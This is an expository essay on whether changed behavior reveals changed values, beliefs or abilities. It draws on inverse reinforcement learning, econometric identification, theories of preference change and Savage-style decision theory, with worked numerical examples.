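# When behavior changes, can we tell whether values, beliefs or abilities changed?

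## What are the three explanations, and what would it take to tell them apart?

A person's behavior depends on what she wants, what she believes and what she is able to do, so when it changes, one or more of these may have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces changes of preference to beliefs, values, tastes or a mixture of them. Gaining or losing an ability can change behavior just as much. Several fields try to infer the causes of behavior from the behavior itself. Decision theorists ask when choices reveal a person's probabilities and utilities. Econometricians fit models of wants and expectations to records of what people have done. Since about 2000, computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior.

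A record of past behavior is often not enough to predict what people would do under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the rate, so past sales are a poor guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to compute how they would respond to taxes they had never faced. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the econometric and machine-learning work, uses this case to show what knowing people's preferences adds to a summary of their past choices.

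### A commuter who stops cycling

A commuter cycles to work on 80% of days in spring and on 20% of days in autumn. On the other days she takes the bus. Suppose the weather, the roads and the bus service stay the same, so that whatever changed, changed in her. Count a bus trip as worth 0. A bike trip is then worth v − pL, where v is the pleasure of riding, p is the chance of a crash as she judges it, and L is how bad a crash would be for her. Her probability of cycling on any given day is

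1 / (1 + exp(−0.693 × (v − pL)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, each extra unit of worth doubles the odds of the bike against the bus. In spring v is 3, p is 0.1 and L is 10. Cycling is worth 3 − 1 = 2, the odds are 4 to 1, and she rides on 80% of days. (Few real cyclists expect to crash on one ride in ten; the figures are there to keep the arithmetic easy.)

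The autumn figure of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so cycling has to be worth −2. Many different changes could produce that value.

| What changed | v | p | L | Cost of a bad knee | Worth of cycling | Days cycled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spring) | 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Values: she dreads a crash more | 3 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 | −2 | 20% |
| Beliefs: she thinks a crash likelier | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | −2 | 20% |
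| Skill: each ride now hurts | 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | −2 | 20% |

Several modest changes can also combine to produce the same result. If L doubles to 20, p doubles to 0.2 and a mildly sore knee subtracts 1, cycling is again worth −2 to her.

The two percentages are part of the commuter's policy. An agent's policy is what it does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. Her values are what she wants for its own sake, expressed as numbers, here v and L. IRL researchers call these a reward function, and economists call them utility. Her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to states of the world and to the results of her actions, here p.

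Ability, which I will call *capacity*, covers both how well someone carries out an action (*skill*) and how well she picks actions that serve her values (*competence*). A darts player can aim at the wrong part of the board, or aim well and miss. Researchers who estimate ability from play have had to separate the two. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) describes an early method that compared a player's average reward with what perfectly rational players at various skill levels would earn. A player who threw well but aimed badly would get a low skill estimate. A later method, JEEDS, estimates skill and competence together, using the executed actions to estimate skill and the rewards to estimate competence.

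### Can worse choosing explain the autumn figure?

The commuter's formula is the two-option case of softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice or, in economics, the multinomial logit. A softmax chooser takes each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled worth, so she picks better options more often, but not always. Rawat and Rust scale worth by dividing it by a number σ. In the limit as σ shrinks to zero, the agent always takes the best option, and as σ grows without limit, her choices become evenly random. For the commuter, 1/σ is 0.693.

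Choosing more carelessly would lower the 0.693 and leave everything else as it was in spring. If it halves, the odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1 and she cycles on 67% of days. If it falls to zero, she chooses at random and cycles on 50%. She never drops below 50%, because cycling is still worth more to her than the bus. So in this model lower competence cannot by itself explain cycling on 20% of days. She would have to lean systematically towards the option she finds worse. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that if a theory allows errors of every kind, an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behavior, even by favoring simpler explanations.

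We still can't tell how much her values or beliefs changed without knowing whether her competence changed too. If her choices became half as sensitive to worth over the summer, cycling would have to be worth −4 to explain the 20%, and L would have to be 70 rather than 50.

It is also unclear whether the randomness reflects incompetence. In the econometric reading Rawat and Rust describe, the agent always picks her best option, and her choices look random only because she knows things the observer does not, such as that her bag is heavy one morning or that a friend is on the bus the next. Much of the IRL literature instead treats the randomness as part of what the agent is trying to do. Both readings lead to the same formula, so if her choices follow the worth of her options less closely, her judgment may be worse, or more things the observer didn't record may be affecting them.

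### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Suppose an observer has watched ten autumn mornings and seen two rides. The rider's true rate might still be 50%, since a rate of 50% produces two or fewer rides in ten mornings about one time in eighteen. Twenty rides in a hundred mornings would be enough to estimate the rate to within about eight percentage points, and ten thousand mornings would narrow that to within one. But even ten thousand mornings couldn't show which autumn row of the table is right, because they all give exactly 20%.

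In econometrics, a quantity is identified if, given the model, only one value of it is consistent with everything "knowable from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have" (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). For the commuter, that knowledge is the pair of rates, 80% and 20%, and it does not identify v, p, L or the cost of the knee. The autumn rows are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same data. Lewbel places identification logically before estimation, since no estimation method can be relied on to find a quantity that even unlimited data would not determine. Machine-learning researchers use the term in much the same way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats a model's parameters as identified if one could recover them from infinite, exhaustive samples.

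Lewbel recounts the textbook case from 1915, in which Philip Wright looked at what seemed to be an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron, as if buyers wanted more when the price rose. Shifts in demand had actually traced out a supply curve. Supply and demand together determine prices and quantities, much as the commuter's wants, beliefs and abilities together determine her rides.

For sequential choices in general, Rawat and Rust treat the policy as the output of a function whose inputs are the agent's patience, rewards and beliefs, and ask whether one can run the function backwards. Without further restrictions one cannot, since there are more unknown inputs than there are numbers in the policy. The cycling example has the same defect in miniature: p and L enter only as a product, so 0.1 × 50 and 0.5 × 10 come to the same thing. (Decision theorists have a general proof that this is no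 accident of the example.)

People still offer explanations. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed subjects short episodes of an agent going to a place to eat and asked them to explain its behavior in writing. Subjects weren't told what the agent liked or whether its beliefs were true. They attributed the same moves to false beliefs, to preferences, or to time inconsistency, which means planning one thing and then doing another when the time comes. Explanations based on beliefs or preferences were rated higher than those based on inconsistency. That ranking is reasonable, but it must partly reflect what the subjects already thought was normal for people.

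No number of ordinary autumn mornings could separate the three explanations of the commuter's behavior, so the observer needs a different kind of observation. Suppose someone tells the commuter in autumn that the chance of a crash is one in twenty. If her beliefs had changed, cycling is now worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and she rides on 85% of days. If she had come to dread a crash more, it is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and she rides on 59%. If she has a bad knee, it is worth −1.5 and she rides on 26%. The observer could tell these rates apart within a few weeks, assuming that the commuter believes what she is told and that hearing it changes nothing else about her.

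Knowledge from outside the data can also help tell the explanations apart. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, whose values are clearer than a commuter's. A server wants to win the game, so winning is assigned a value of 1 and losing a value of 0. With these values fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from the direction of the serves alone how servers think each serve affects their chances.

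### Is an aching knee a lost ability or a new dislike?

The one-in-twenty experiment cannot tell one pair of explanations apart. Suppose that, instead of a bad knee subtracting 4 from the value of each ride, the commuter's pleasure in riding falls by 4, from 3 to −1. She cycles on 20% of days, and on 26% after the good news about crashes, just as she did with the bad knee. The two changes are the same in the formula, which raises the question of whether they differ outside it.

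In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that physical illness shrinks the set of things a person can do, whereas most mental illnesses are unusual preferences. For doubtful cases he proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test": if a change of incentives alone changes the behavior, the person was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. The commuter would surely ride with a gun to her head, whether or not her knee is sore, so by this test she has a preference. Yet Caplan also counts the slower walking pace of someone with flu as a tighter constraint, and the commuter could not match her old time even at gunpoint. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the thing she has stopped doing is "cycling to work" or "cycling to work in twenty minutes".

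The test is even weaker at showing whether fear, belief or pain had kept her off the bike, because a bonus worth 4 per ride would bring her back to 80% in every autumn row of the table. Incentives can show that she is not strictly unable to ride.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, thinks there is no sharp line between a preference and an inability. He imagines a demon that controls his leg nerves with a dimmer switch. At 25% he can shamble a short way in extreme pain if the demon threatens to kill him, and at 24% he tries his best and fails. On Caplan's view, a preference against walking would become an inability between those two settings, but Alexander sees only a difference of degree. He would rather look at internal states. A person with migraine and a person without it both prefer not to be in terrible pain, but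 the one with migraine has to avoid bright light to satisfy that preference.

That seems the better reason for treating the knee as a matter of skill. The commuter disliked pain just as much in spring, and only the amount of pain a ride causes has changed. But this classification depends on where we choose to draw the boundary of her values, and the number of rides she takes doesn't settle that choice. Alexander concedes that one could describe even a preference for Pepsi over Coke as a constraint, namely that one suffers whenever one has to drink Coke, but he finds that description useless.

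### Why a new preference for the bus is not yet a new value

The commuter prefers the bus in every autumn row. Her preference has changed, but it is instrumental, meaning that she wants the bus because of what she believes the two trips lead to. A final preference is for something for its own sake. Philosophers also call these two kinds of preference extrinsic and intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop using the toothpaste, but she will care about her teeth as much as before.

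Instrumental preferences can outlast the reasons for them, which makes them hard to recognize. The 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry discusses Richard Brandt's case of a rich man whose aversion to luxury began in a childhood of poverty. If he still believes that spending will ruin him, the aversion is instrumental, and correcting the belief should remove it. But he may now dislike luxury for its own sake, in which case he could agree that he can afford it and still not want it, without being irrational. Whether the aversion goes away when the belief is corrected is therefore some evidence of which kind it is. Similarly, the commuter might seem to accept the reassuring crash figures and still take the bus, either because her fear has become a final dislike of cycling or because she doesn't quite believe the figures.

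Some economists would reject the question because they think preferences are just patterns of choice. On this behaviorist view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts with a "mentalist" one, there is nothing to add once we have said that the commuter now chooses the bus. Mentalists reply that this may work for a choice between two pieces of candy, but not for a choice of what to study, which depends on what one expects the course to lead to. The commuter's choice also depends on what she expects. And even a behaviorist who only wants to predict rides needs to know whether the next figure will be 85%, 59% or 26%.

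A single number can also combine final and instrumental values. In the table, a rise in L from 10 to 50 represents a change of values, but a change of belief could produce the same rise. If the commuter dreads a crash mainly because she would miss six weeks of work, and over the summer she learned that her employer does not pay sick leave, then L rises even though she wants what she always wanted. The same could be true of v, if part of the pleasure of riding was the thought that it kept her healthy. The remaining values might be broken down further in the same way, and it is not obvious that anything final has to be left at the end.

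## Can every change of preference be explained as a change of belief?

Stigler and Becker (1977) took this breakdown of preferences about as far as possible. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that basic tastes hardly change over time and hardly differ between people. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which they reinterpreted to mean that people don't argue about tastes, just as they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year. On this view, when behavior changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, even one that is well hidden.

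Stigler and Becker argue that people use the things they buy to produce what they actually want, such as health, social standing and the enjoyment of music. They call these products commodities. Producing a commodity takes purchased goods, time, knowledge and skill, so it has a cost even though it isn't sold. Economists call this cost a shadow price. If the shadow price falls for one person but not for her neighbor, she will produce and consume more of the commodity than before, even though her tastes haven't changed.

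### Growing fonder of music

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste stays the same and the listener gets better at listening. In their model, she values music appreciation, which she produces by combining hours of listening with skill built up through past listening and education.

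As an invented example, suppose an hour of listening yields S units of appreciation, where S is the listener's skill. A beginner with S = 1 needs one hour per unit, and a practiced listener with S = 2 needs half an hour. Suppose also that the number of units she wants each week is 4 divided by the square of the hours each unit takes. As a beginner she wants 4 units and listens for 4 hours. Once her skill has doubled, she wants 16 units and listens for 8 hours. Her listening has doubled, even though the rule that determines how many units she wants has not changed.

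The result depends on how strongly she responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If she wants 4 units divided by the *square root* of the price, doubling her skill raises her music appreciation to 5.7 units but cuts her listening time to 2.8 hours. She also has an investment motive to listen, since an hour today makes every later hour more productive. That motive weakens as she has fewer years left to enjoy the skill, so Stigler and Becker expect the young to be more drawn to music.

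They treat heroin as the same process in reverse. The user wants euphoria, and past euphoria makes the next unit harder to produce. If S falls from 1 to 0.5 under the same square-root rule, consumption of euphoria drops from 4 units to 2.8, while doses rise from 4 to 5.7. On this account, unresponsive demand causes the addiction, whereas people usually suppose that addiction makes demand unresponsive.

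The listener's skill has grown and the addict's capacity for euphoria has shrunk, but neither story involves a change of belief. Advertising does change beliefs in this model. It persuades a buyer, rightly or wrongly, that a given amount of the product will yield more of what she already wanted. Fashion works through circumstances. The woman who bought a bustle wanted social distinction, and bustles stopped providing it. So the thesis is broader than the claim that all preference change is learning. It attributes every change to belief, capacity or circumstances, and none to values.

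The heroin case is the least convincing. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of the nervous system, years of use would probably change some of them. A model with fixed tastes can correctly predict how many doses people take and still be wrong about what the drug did to them. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is an awkward gap in a theory that gives everyone the same tastes.

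### Bradley's three models

The philosopher Richard Bradley asked how much preference change can be described while basic desires stay fixed. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) sets out three models, each allowing more to vary than the last. Much of the formal framework appears in Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) and comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It represents a person's state of mind with two functions. The function p gives her degree of belief in each proposition, and v gives the proposition's desirability, meaning how welcome the news that it is true would be. A proposition's desirability is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

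Bradley's example is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Suppose white with fish is worth 4 to him, red with meat 3, and either mismatch 0. If fish and meat are equally likely, white has an expected value of 2 and red 1.5, so he picks white.

In *classical conditioning*, he learns some proposition A for certain. His new degree of belief in any X is his old degree of belief in X given A, and his new desirability for X is v(X and A) − v(A). Subtracting v(A) only resets the zero point. For example, he phones the hosts, learns that they are serving meat, and now prefers red by 3 to 0. His fundamental beliefs and desires have not changed, because he already preferred red supposing the hosts served meat. The model covers only changes that follow from the content of what he learns. As Bradley points out, someone who learns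 about the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily may find that other attitudes have changed too.

*Jeffrey conditioning* drops the requirement of certainty. Suppose the line is bad and the guest hears something that was probably "meat". His probability for meat rises to 80%, and he recomputes his other beliefs from it with the formula

q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

Here p is the old belief function, q is the new one, and the Aᵢ are the possibilities whose probabilities shifted, in this case fish and meat. White is now worth 0.8 and red 2.4. This second model can also represent changes in the prior beliefs that a person brings to the evidence, but it still keeps her fundamental desires fixed.

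*Generalized conditioning* lets the desires move as well. If w is the new desirability function,

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

For each possibility, we take the old value, add any change in how much the person likes it, and multiply the result by its new probability. Suppose the guest has come to enjoy red wine with fish as much as with meat, and still doesn't know what is for dinner. Red is now worth 3 and white 2. In all three cases he brings a bottle of red.

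Becker's thesis, at least where it relies on beliefs to explain behavior, requires one of the first two models to be sufficient. None of the models represents skill separately, so a trained ear would have to enter as a higher probability that a concert leads to enjoyment. Bradley objects that keeping tastes fixed may require supposing changes in underlying beliefs that are just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better constrained by the evidence.

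The third model has the opposite problem, because it can fit any change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, notes that generalized conditioning can lead from any state of mind to any other, given a suitable set of possibilities. A good fit is therefore no evidence that desires changed. The model can also leave the new preferences undetermined. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. At least one other comparison must then change, but the formula doesn't determine whether Bangladeshi food ends up first, second or last. Grüne-Yanoff would add a principle of conservatism, on which people should revise no more than consistency requires. That rules out only putting Bangladeshi food second, which would reverse all three original comparisons.

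### When different things start to matter

A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) find it unsatisfactory to say that he merely learned something from the crash. In their model, each option has a position on several dimensions, but only the "motivationally salient" dimensions help form the person's preferences. Preferences change when a dimension becomes salient or stops being salient.

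They impose two conditions. If two options are alike on every salient dimension, the person is indifferent between them. And, in the simpler version of the second condition, a newly salient dimension can alter her preference between two options only if they differ on it. Provided that at least three dimensions are capable of making a difference, preferences meet the conditions exactly when they fit the formula

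u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the salient dimensions j

The value functions vⱼ stay the same throughout, and only the list of dimensions in the sum changes.

Dietrich and List's example is the move away from big cars. An SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 5 and 7. When only convenience is salient to buyers, they prefer the SUV by 8 to 5. When efficiency becomes salient too, they prefer the small car by 12 to 10. They knew all along that SUVs burn a lot of fuel. But petrol prices also rose, and Dietrich and List only presume that a shift would remain after accounting for them, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish that it contributed to the move.

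A better argument for their view is that a feature can stop being salient to someone. A person who grows rich may stop caring about how a policy affects poverty while still remembering everything he knew about poverty. A standard Bayesian learner never loses information, so it is hard to explain this change as learning. One can still do so, but only by assuming that people have beliefs about a much larger and stranger set of possibilities.

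The model is also restrictive, because each dimension is either included in the sum or left out. If the commuter from the last section already cared about crashes, the formula can't represent her coming to dread them five times as much, unless we split the crash into several dimensions (such as the pain and the lost wages) and add them one at a time.

### What choices could refute such a model?

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, put a similar idea in a form that data could contradict. They suppose that an analyst knows the attributes of every option and sees how a person ranks all the options in each of several periods. The analyst infers from the rankings which attributes matter to the person, without asking her.

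Suppose an employer sees each candidate's education, experience and gender. If she strictly prefers one of two candidates who differ only in gender, gender is a *revealed relevant attribute*. Often no such pair exists. If she prefers a man with two years' experience to an equally educated woman with none, and no other pair isolates either attribute, the analyst has to count experience and gender as relevant together. Attributes can be relevant in this sense without her knowing what drives her choices.

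Under the first axiom, *Restricted Reversals*, her rankings may change only through changes in which attributes are relevant. If a pair of candidates in one period looks the same as a pair in another once each period's irrelevant attributes are blanked out, she must rank the two pairs alike. For example, education and experience might both matter to her at first, and she might prefer an uneducated woman with two years' experience to an uneducated woman with none. If only experience matters later, and she is then indifferent between an educated woman with two years' experience and an educated man with none, she violates the axiom, because with education and gender blanked out this is the same comparison of two years against none.

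Under the second axiom, *Acyclicity*, she may not change her mind twice about the same attributes unless something else has changed meanwhile. Suppose she first ranks candidates by gender alone and later by experience alone. This shows that she could revise her attitude to both attributes and that she settled on experience. She may not then return to gender alone, use both, or use neither unless the relevance of education also changes. She could, for example, move on to education alone.

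Boissonnet and colleagues prove that rankings satisfy both axioms exactly when two fixed orderings can generate them. One ranks bundles of attributes and determines a person's choices within each period. The other, a "meta-preference", ranks the possible sets of relevant attributes. She adopts the highest-ranked set she can reach, given which attributes she has become aware of and can therefore question. A real change in which attributes are relevant to her should affect many comparisons. An employer who stops caring about gender in one comparison, for example, has to stop caring about it in every comparison that depends on it.

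If the data break the first axiom, the analyst may have missed an attribute, or the ordering of attributes may itself have changed. If they break the second, this suggests that preferences changed without consistent deliberation, for example through a nudge or conformity. The relevant attributes may also differ from the revealed ones. So the analyst cannot tell from a failed test which explanation is right.

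Passing the test also leaves the cause of the change unclear, because the model contains no uncertainty. An employer might stop considering gender when ranking candidates because she has decided that using it is unfair, or because she has learned that it doesn't predict how well people work. Her rankings could be identical in both cases. Boissonnet and colleagues regard belief updating as a complement to their model and accept that both can happen at once.

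One version of the model predicts, unlike ideal Bayesian learning, that the order in which a person learns facts can affect her final choice. In this version, she adopts whichever relevant attributes make her best option look best. Suppose candidate R scores 9 for conviction and −6 for honesty, and candidate D scores 4 and 1. A voter who first watches a debate cares about conviction and favors R, at 9. When she then hears of R's corruption, taking honesty into account would leave her best option at only 5, so she ignores honesty and still favors R. A second voter with the same values hears about the corruption first, makes honesty relevant, and favors D. After the debate she adds conviction, and D still wins by 5 to 3. The two voters learned the same facts but ended up favoring different candidates. Real people forget things and anchor on first impressions, though, so an order effect would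 count against ideal learning without showing that anyone's preferences had changed.

Boissonnet and colleagues keep the ordering of attribute bundles fixed throughout, because if it could change, almost any sequence of choices would fit their account. They consider an employer who drops gender as a criterion and later takes it up again because of an affirmative action policy. They would count the policy as a further attribute, so that her taste regarding gender stays the same and she now responds to the combination of gender and policy. That may describe her correctly, but it applies to the ordering of attribute bundles the same strategy that Stigler and Becker used for music, which is to hold the underlying preference fixed and explain the change by something else.

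### Finding out what one wanted all along

A person can also be wrong about her own values. Someone who expected to hate gardening, but tries it and loves it, might say that she discovered a liking, and that her belief about herself changed, not her values. John Wentworth and David Lorell defend a view of this kind in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), which treats the brain's reward signals as evidence about a person's values. Readers can learn things about Harry Potter and make mistakes about him even though he does not exist. Wentworth and Lorell think people can learn about their values in much the same way, even if there is no object for those values to match.

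An experiment on rats challenges this view. The neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats shrank from the lever. After the experimenters depleted the rats' bodies of salt, the rats went eagerly to the lever before tasting salt in their new state. They had had no rewarding experience of salt, so it is hard to see what evidence about their values they could have gained. A defender can answer that the rats had always valued salt when short of it, and now sensed that they were short. This answer is coherent, but it replaces "salt" with "salt when short of salt" as the object of the rats' desire. If we may redescribe what was desired after the fact, we can explain any change of preference as a discovery.

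The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes the replacement of values from their development and their refinement. In the ordinary sense of these words, the businessman after the crash looks like a case of replacement. The gardener may have developed a value that was there only in outline, and a wine drinker who begins to care about acidity has refined one. "Discovery" describes refinement well and replacement badly. For the cases in between, it matters whether the new liking depended on something already particular to the person. If a year of exposure to chess or opera would have made the gardener just as fond of either, then exposure mostly explains her liking for gardening, and "discovery" is not a very accurate word for the change.

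### Is the dispute with Becker about facts?

Callahan (2001) finds Stigler and Becker's use of the word "tastes" startling in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article that borrows their title. In common speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year has changed her tastes. If Stigler and Becker use the word only for whatever did not change, their claim that tastes are stable is true by definition and has little content.

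Stigler and Becker write that in their treatment of advertising "more than a simple change in language is involved", and they derive predictions from it. In the conventional theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising, but in theirs it can gain, and it may gain more when the market for the commodity that buyers ultimately want is more competitive. Their music model also predicts that a rise in price will greatly reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods but only slightly reduce the use of harmfully addictive ones.

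These predictions could turn out false, but they don't come from the assumption that tastes are fixed. In the advertising model, the buyer values the quantity of the product multiplied by a number, g, which rises with advertising. Stigler and Becker read g as how much she *believes* each unit gives her. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist they argue against, held that advertising creates wants, and he could read g as how much she *likes* each unit. The equations and the predicted sales are the same on both readings. The skill S in the music model can also be read in two ways. Stigler and Becker themselves mention that one could describe the listener as getting more utility from each additional hour.

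The two readings, then, are only different ways of describing the same purchases or listening hours. The dispute becomes factual when they make different predictions about something else. A buyer who learns that an advertisement was false should lose interest if it worked by changing her beliefs, but she may not if it created a liking. If the music lover has gained skill, she should be able to follow a fugue that once sounded like noise to her. Stigler and Becker's general thesis is harder to test, since they concede that it "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness.

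Boissonnet and colleagues advise researchers to commit to a list of attributes before they look at the choices. Stigler and Becker's explanations would have more content if researchers did something similar, naming the commodity and how to measure a person's skill at producing it before seeing how her behavior changed. For music, a listening test might work. For social distinction, it is much less clear what to measure other than the clothes people later buy, which are part of the behavior being explained.

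## Can choices alone separate beliefs from values?

In the advertising model, the same number could stand for a belief or a liking, and the commuter's estimate of the risk was hard to separate from her dread of a crash. Decision theorists have shown that this problem is general. It arises even when a person makes no mistakes, has consistent preferences, and tells an observer how she would choose between any two options he can describe.

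### Why only the product shows

Suppose a person doesn't know which of several states of the world is the true one, and each option gives her some outcome in each state. Write p(s) for the probability she gives to state s, and u(s, x) for what outcome x is worth to her in that state. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, and economists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. If f(s) is the outcome that option f gives her in state s, she picks the option with the highest expected utility:

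U(f) = Σ p(s) × u(s, f(s))

Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the probability of the state by it, and divide the utilities in that state by it. Each product in the sum stays the same. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, K = Σ p(s)k(s). The new beliefs and values are

q(s) = p(s)k(s) / K and w(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s)

and the new expected utility of any option is U(f)/K. Since K is positive and is the same for every option, the options keep their order. Someone with beliefs q and values w therefore makes exactly the choices of someone with beliefs p and values u.

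For example, a stallholder thinks rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow, and money is as useful to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Ice cream will earn her 20 in the rain and 60 in the sun, and bread will earn 30 either way. The expected value is 40 for ice cream and 30 for bread, so she packs ice cream. Now let k be 4 for rain and 1 for sun. The probabilities become 2 and 0.5, and dividing them by their sum, 2.5, makes the chance of rain 80%. Money in the rain is now worth a quarter of what it was. Ice cream comes to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 and bread to 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 12. Both values have been divided by 2.5, so she still packs ice cream. An observer can't tell from her choice whether she is unsure about the weather or expects rain but has little use for money on a wet day.

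Because k can be any positive number, any set of positive probabilities will fit her choices. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who maximizes expected utility, however differently they behave. Likewise, we can always hold one person's beliefs fixed between two dates and attribute the whole change in her behavior to her values.

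We can't always explain a change in values as a change in beliefs. Baccelli notes that dividing all the utilities in a state by one positive number never changes how someone ranks the outcomes within that state. If the stallholder used to prefer more money to less on wet days and now prefers less, a change in her probability of rain can't explain it. The exception is a state she considers impossible. Someone who gives rain no chance makes the same choices as someone who thinks rain is likely but doesn't care what she gets when it comes, so we can't even tell from someone's choices which states she thinks possible.

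It might seem that watching her learn would help, since evidence ought to move beliefs and leave values alone. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proved that in this framework it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain, and such forecasts are twice as common before rain as before sun. Bayes' rule doubles the odds of rain. On the description that started at 50%, the stallholder now gives rain a 67% chance, and on the one that started at 80% she gives it 89%. Ice cream is worth 33.3 on one description and 11.1 on the other, and bread 30 and 10. The two descriptions still agree on ice cream, and they agree on every other choice too, because the forecast multiplies the weight of each state by the same factor in both. (The one-in-twenty test of the commuter was different, since she adopted a stated probability whatever she had believed before.)

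### How Savage got a unique probability

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have shown that choices alone can separate beliefs from values. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Her utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Savage used bets to compare how likely a person thinks different events are. If she would rather bet on E than on F when the prize is the same, Savage infers that she thinks E is more likely. His axiom P4 requires her preference to stay the same whatever the prize. Another axiom ensures that events can be divided as finely as needed, so that these comparisons can be turned into numerical probabilities.

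Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines this method with a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks each outcome is. In one version, Smith thinks the chances are even but would become more cautious about money if she died. An amount x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet either that the operation will fail or on an event that he gives a 10% chance and that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. With a prize of 9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on failure instead. This switch violates P4, so the theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

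Suppose instead that any amount of money would be half as useful to Smith if his wife died. Now he never violates an axiom. He thinks she has an even chance of living, so a unit of money if she lives adds 0.5 to his expected utility, and a unit if she dies adds 0.25. The theorist assumes that money is equally useful to him either way, and so wrongly infers from this two-to-one ratio that Smith gives her a 2/3 chance of living.

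Savage's axioms exclude utilities that change shape between states but allow utilities that change only in scale. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni calls this assumption a convention. It doesn't follow from the axioms, and no choice among Savage's options could test it.

The convention also leaves open which outcomes count as "the same in every state". Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies, and Baccelli (2019) gives a version of it in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a dollar will be worth either one euro or half a euro tomorrow, and an investor is indifferent between winning a dollar if the dollar holds its value and winning a dollar if it falls. (The sums are small, so each extra unit is worth as much to her as the last.) An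 observer who treats a dollar as the constant outcome infers that she gives each event a chance of 1/2. But if the dollar falls, a euro will buy two dollars, so winning a euro if the dollar falls is worth twice as much to her as winning a euro if it holds. An observer who treats a euro as the constant outcome therefore infers that she gives a fall a chance of 2/3. Her bets satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency.

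Frank Ramsey, who worked on this before Savage, wanted to start from an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. If she is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't, the event's probability should be one half. That follows only if the prize is worth the same to her in both cases, and someone can be indifferent to rain but find money more useful when it rains. Baccelli objects that Ramsey's approach assumes the problem is already solved. Some economists think that choices can reveal beliefs only when a person can influence which state of the world comes about. Baccelli disagrees, but his alternative requires preferences that depart from expected utility.

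### What if every outcome contains further beliefs?

Savage's framework also needs outcomes whose worth doesn't depend on what the person believes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's own examples, a refreshing swim with friends. The worth of the swim depends on how likely one thinks it is to bring on cramp, and the worth of swimming with cramp depends on how likely one thinks it is to end in drowning. So even the ranking of outcomes within a state, which choices do reveal, may not be a ranking of final values. If the stallholder starts to prefer less money on wet days, she may now believe that thieves work in the rain.

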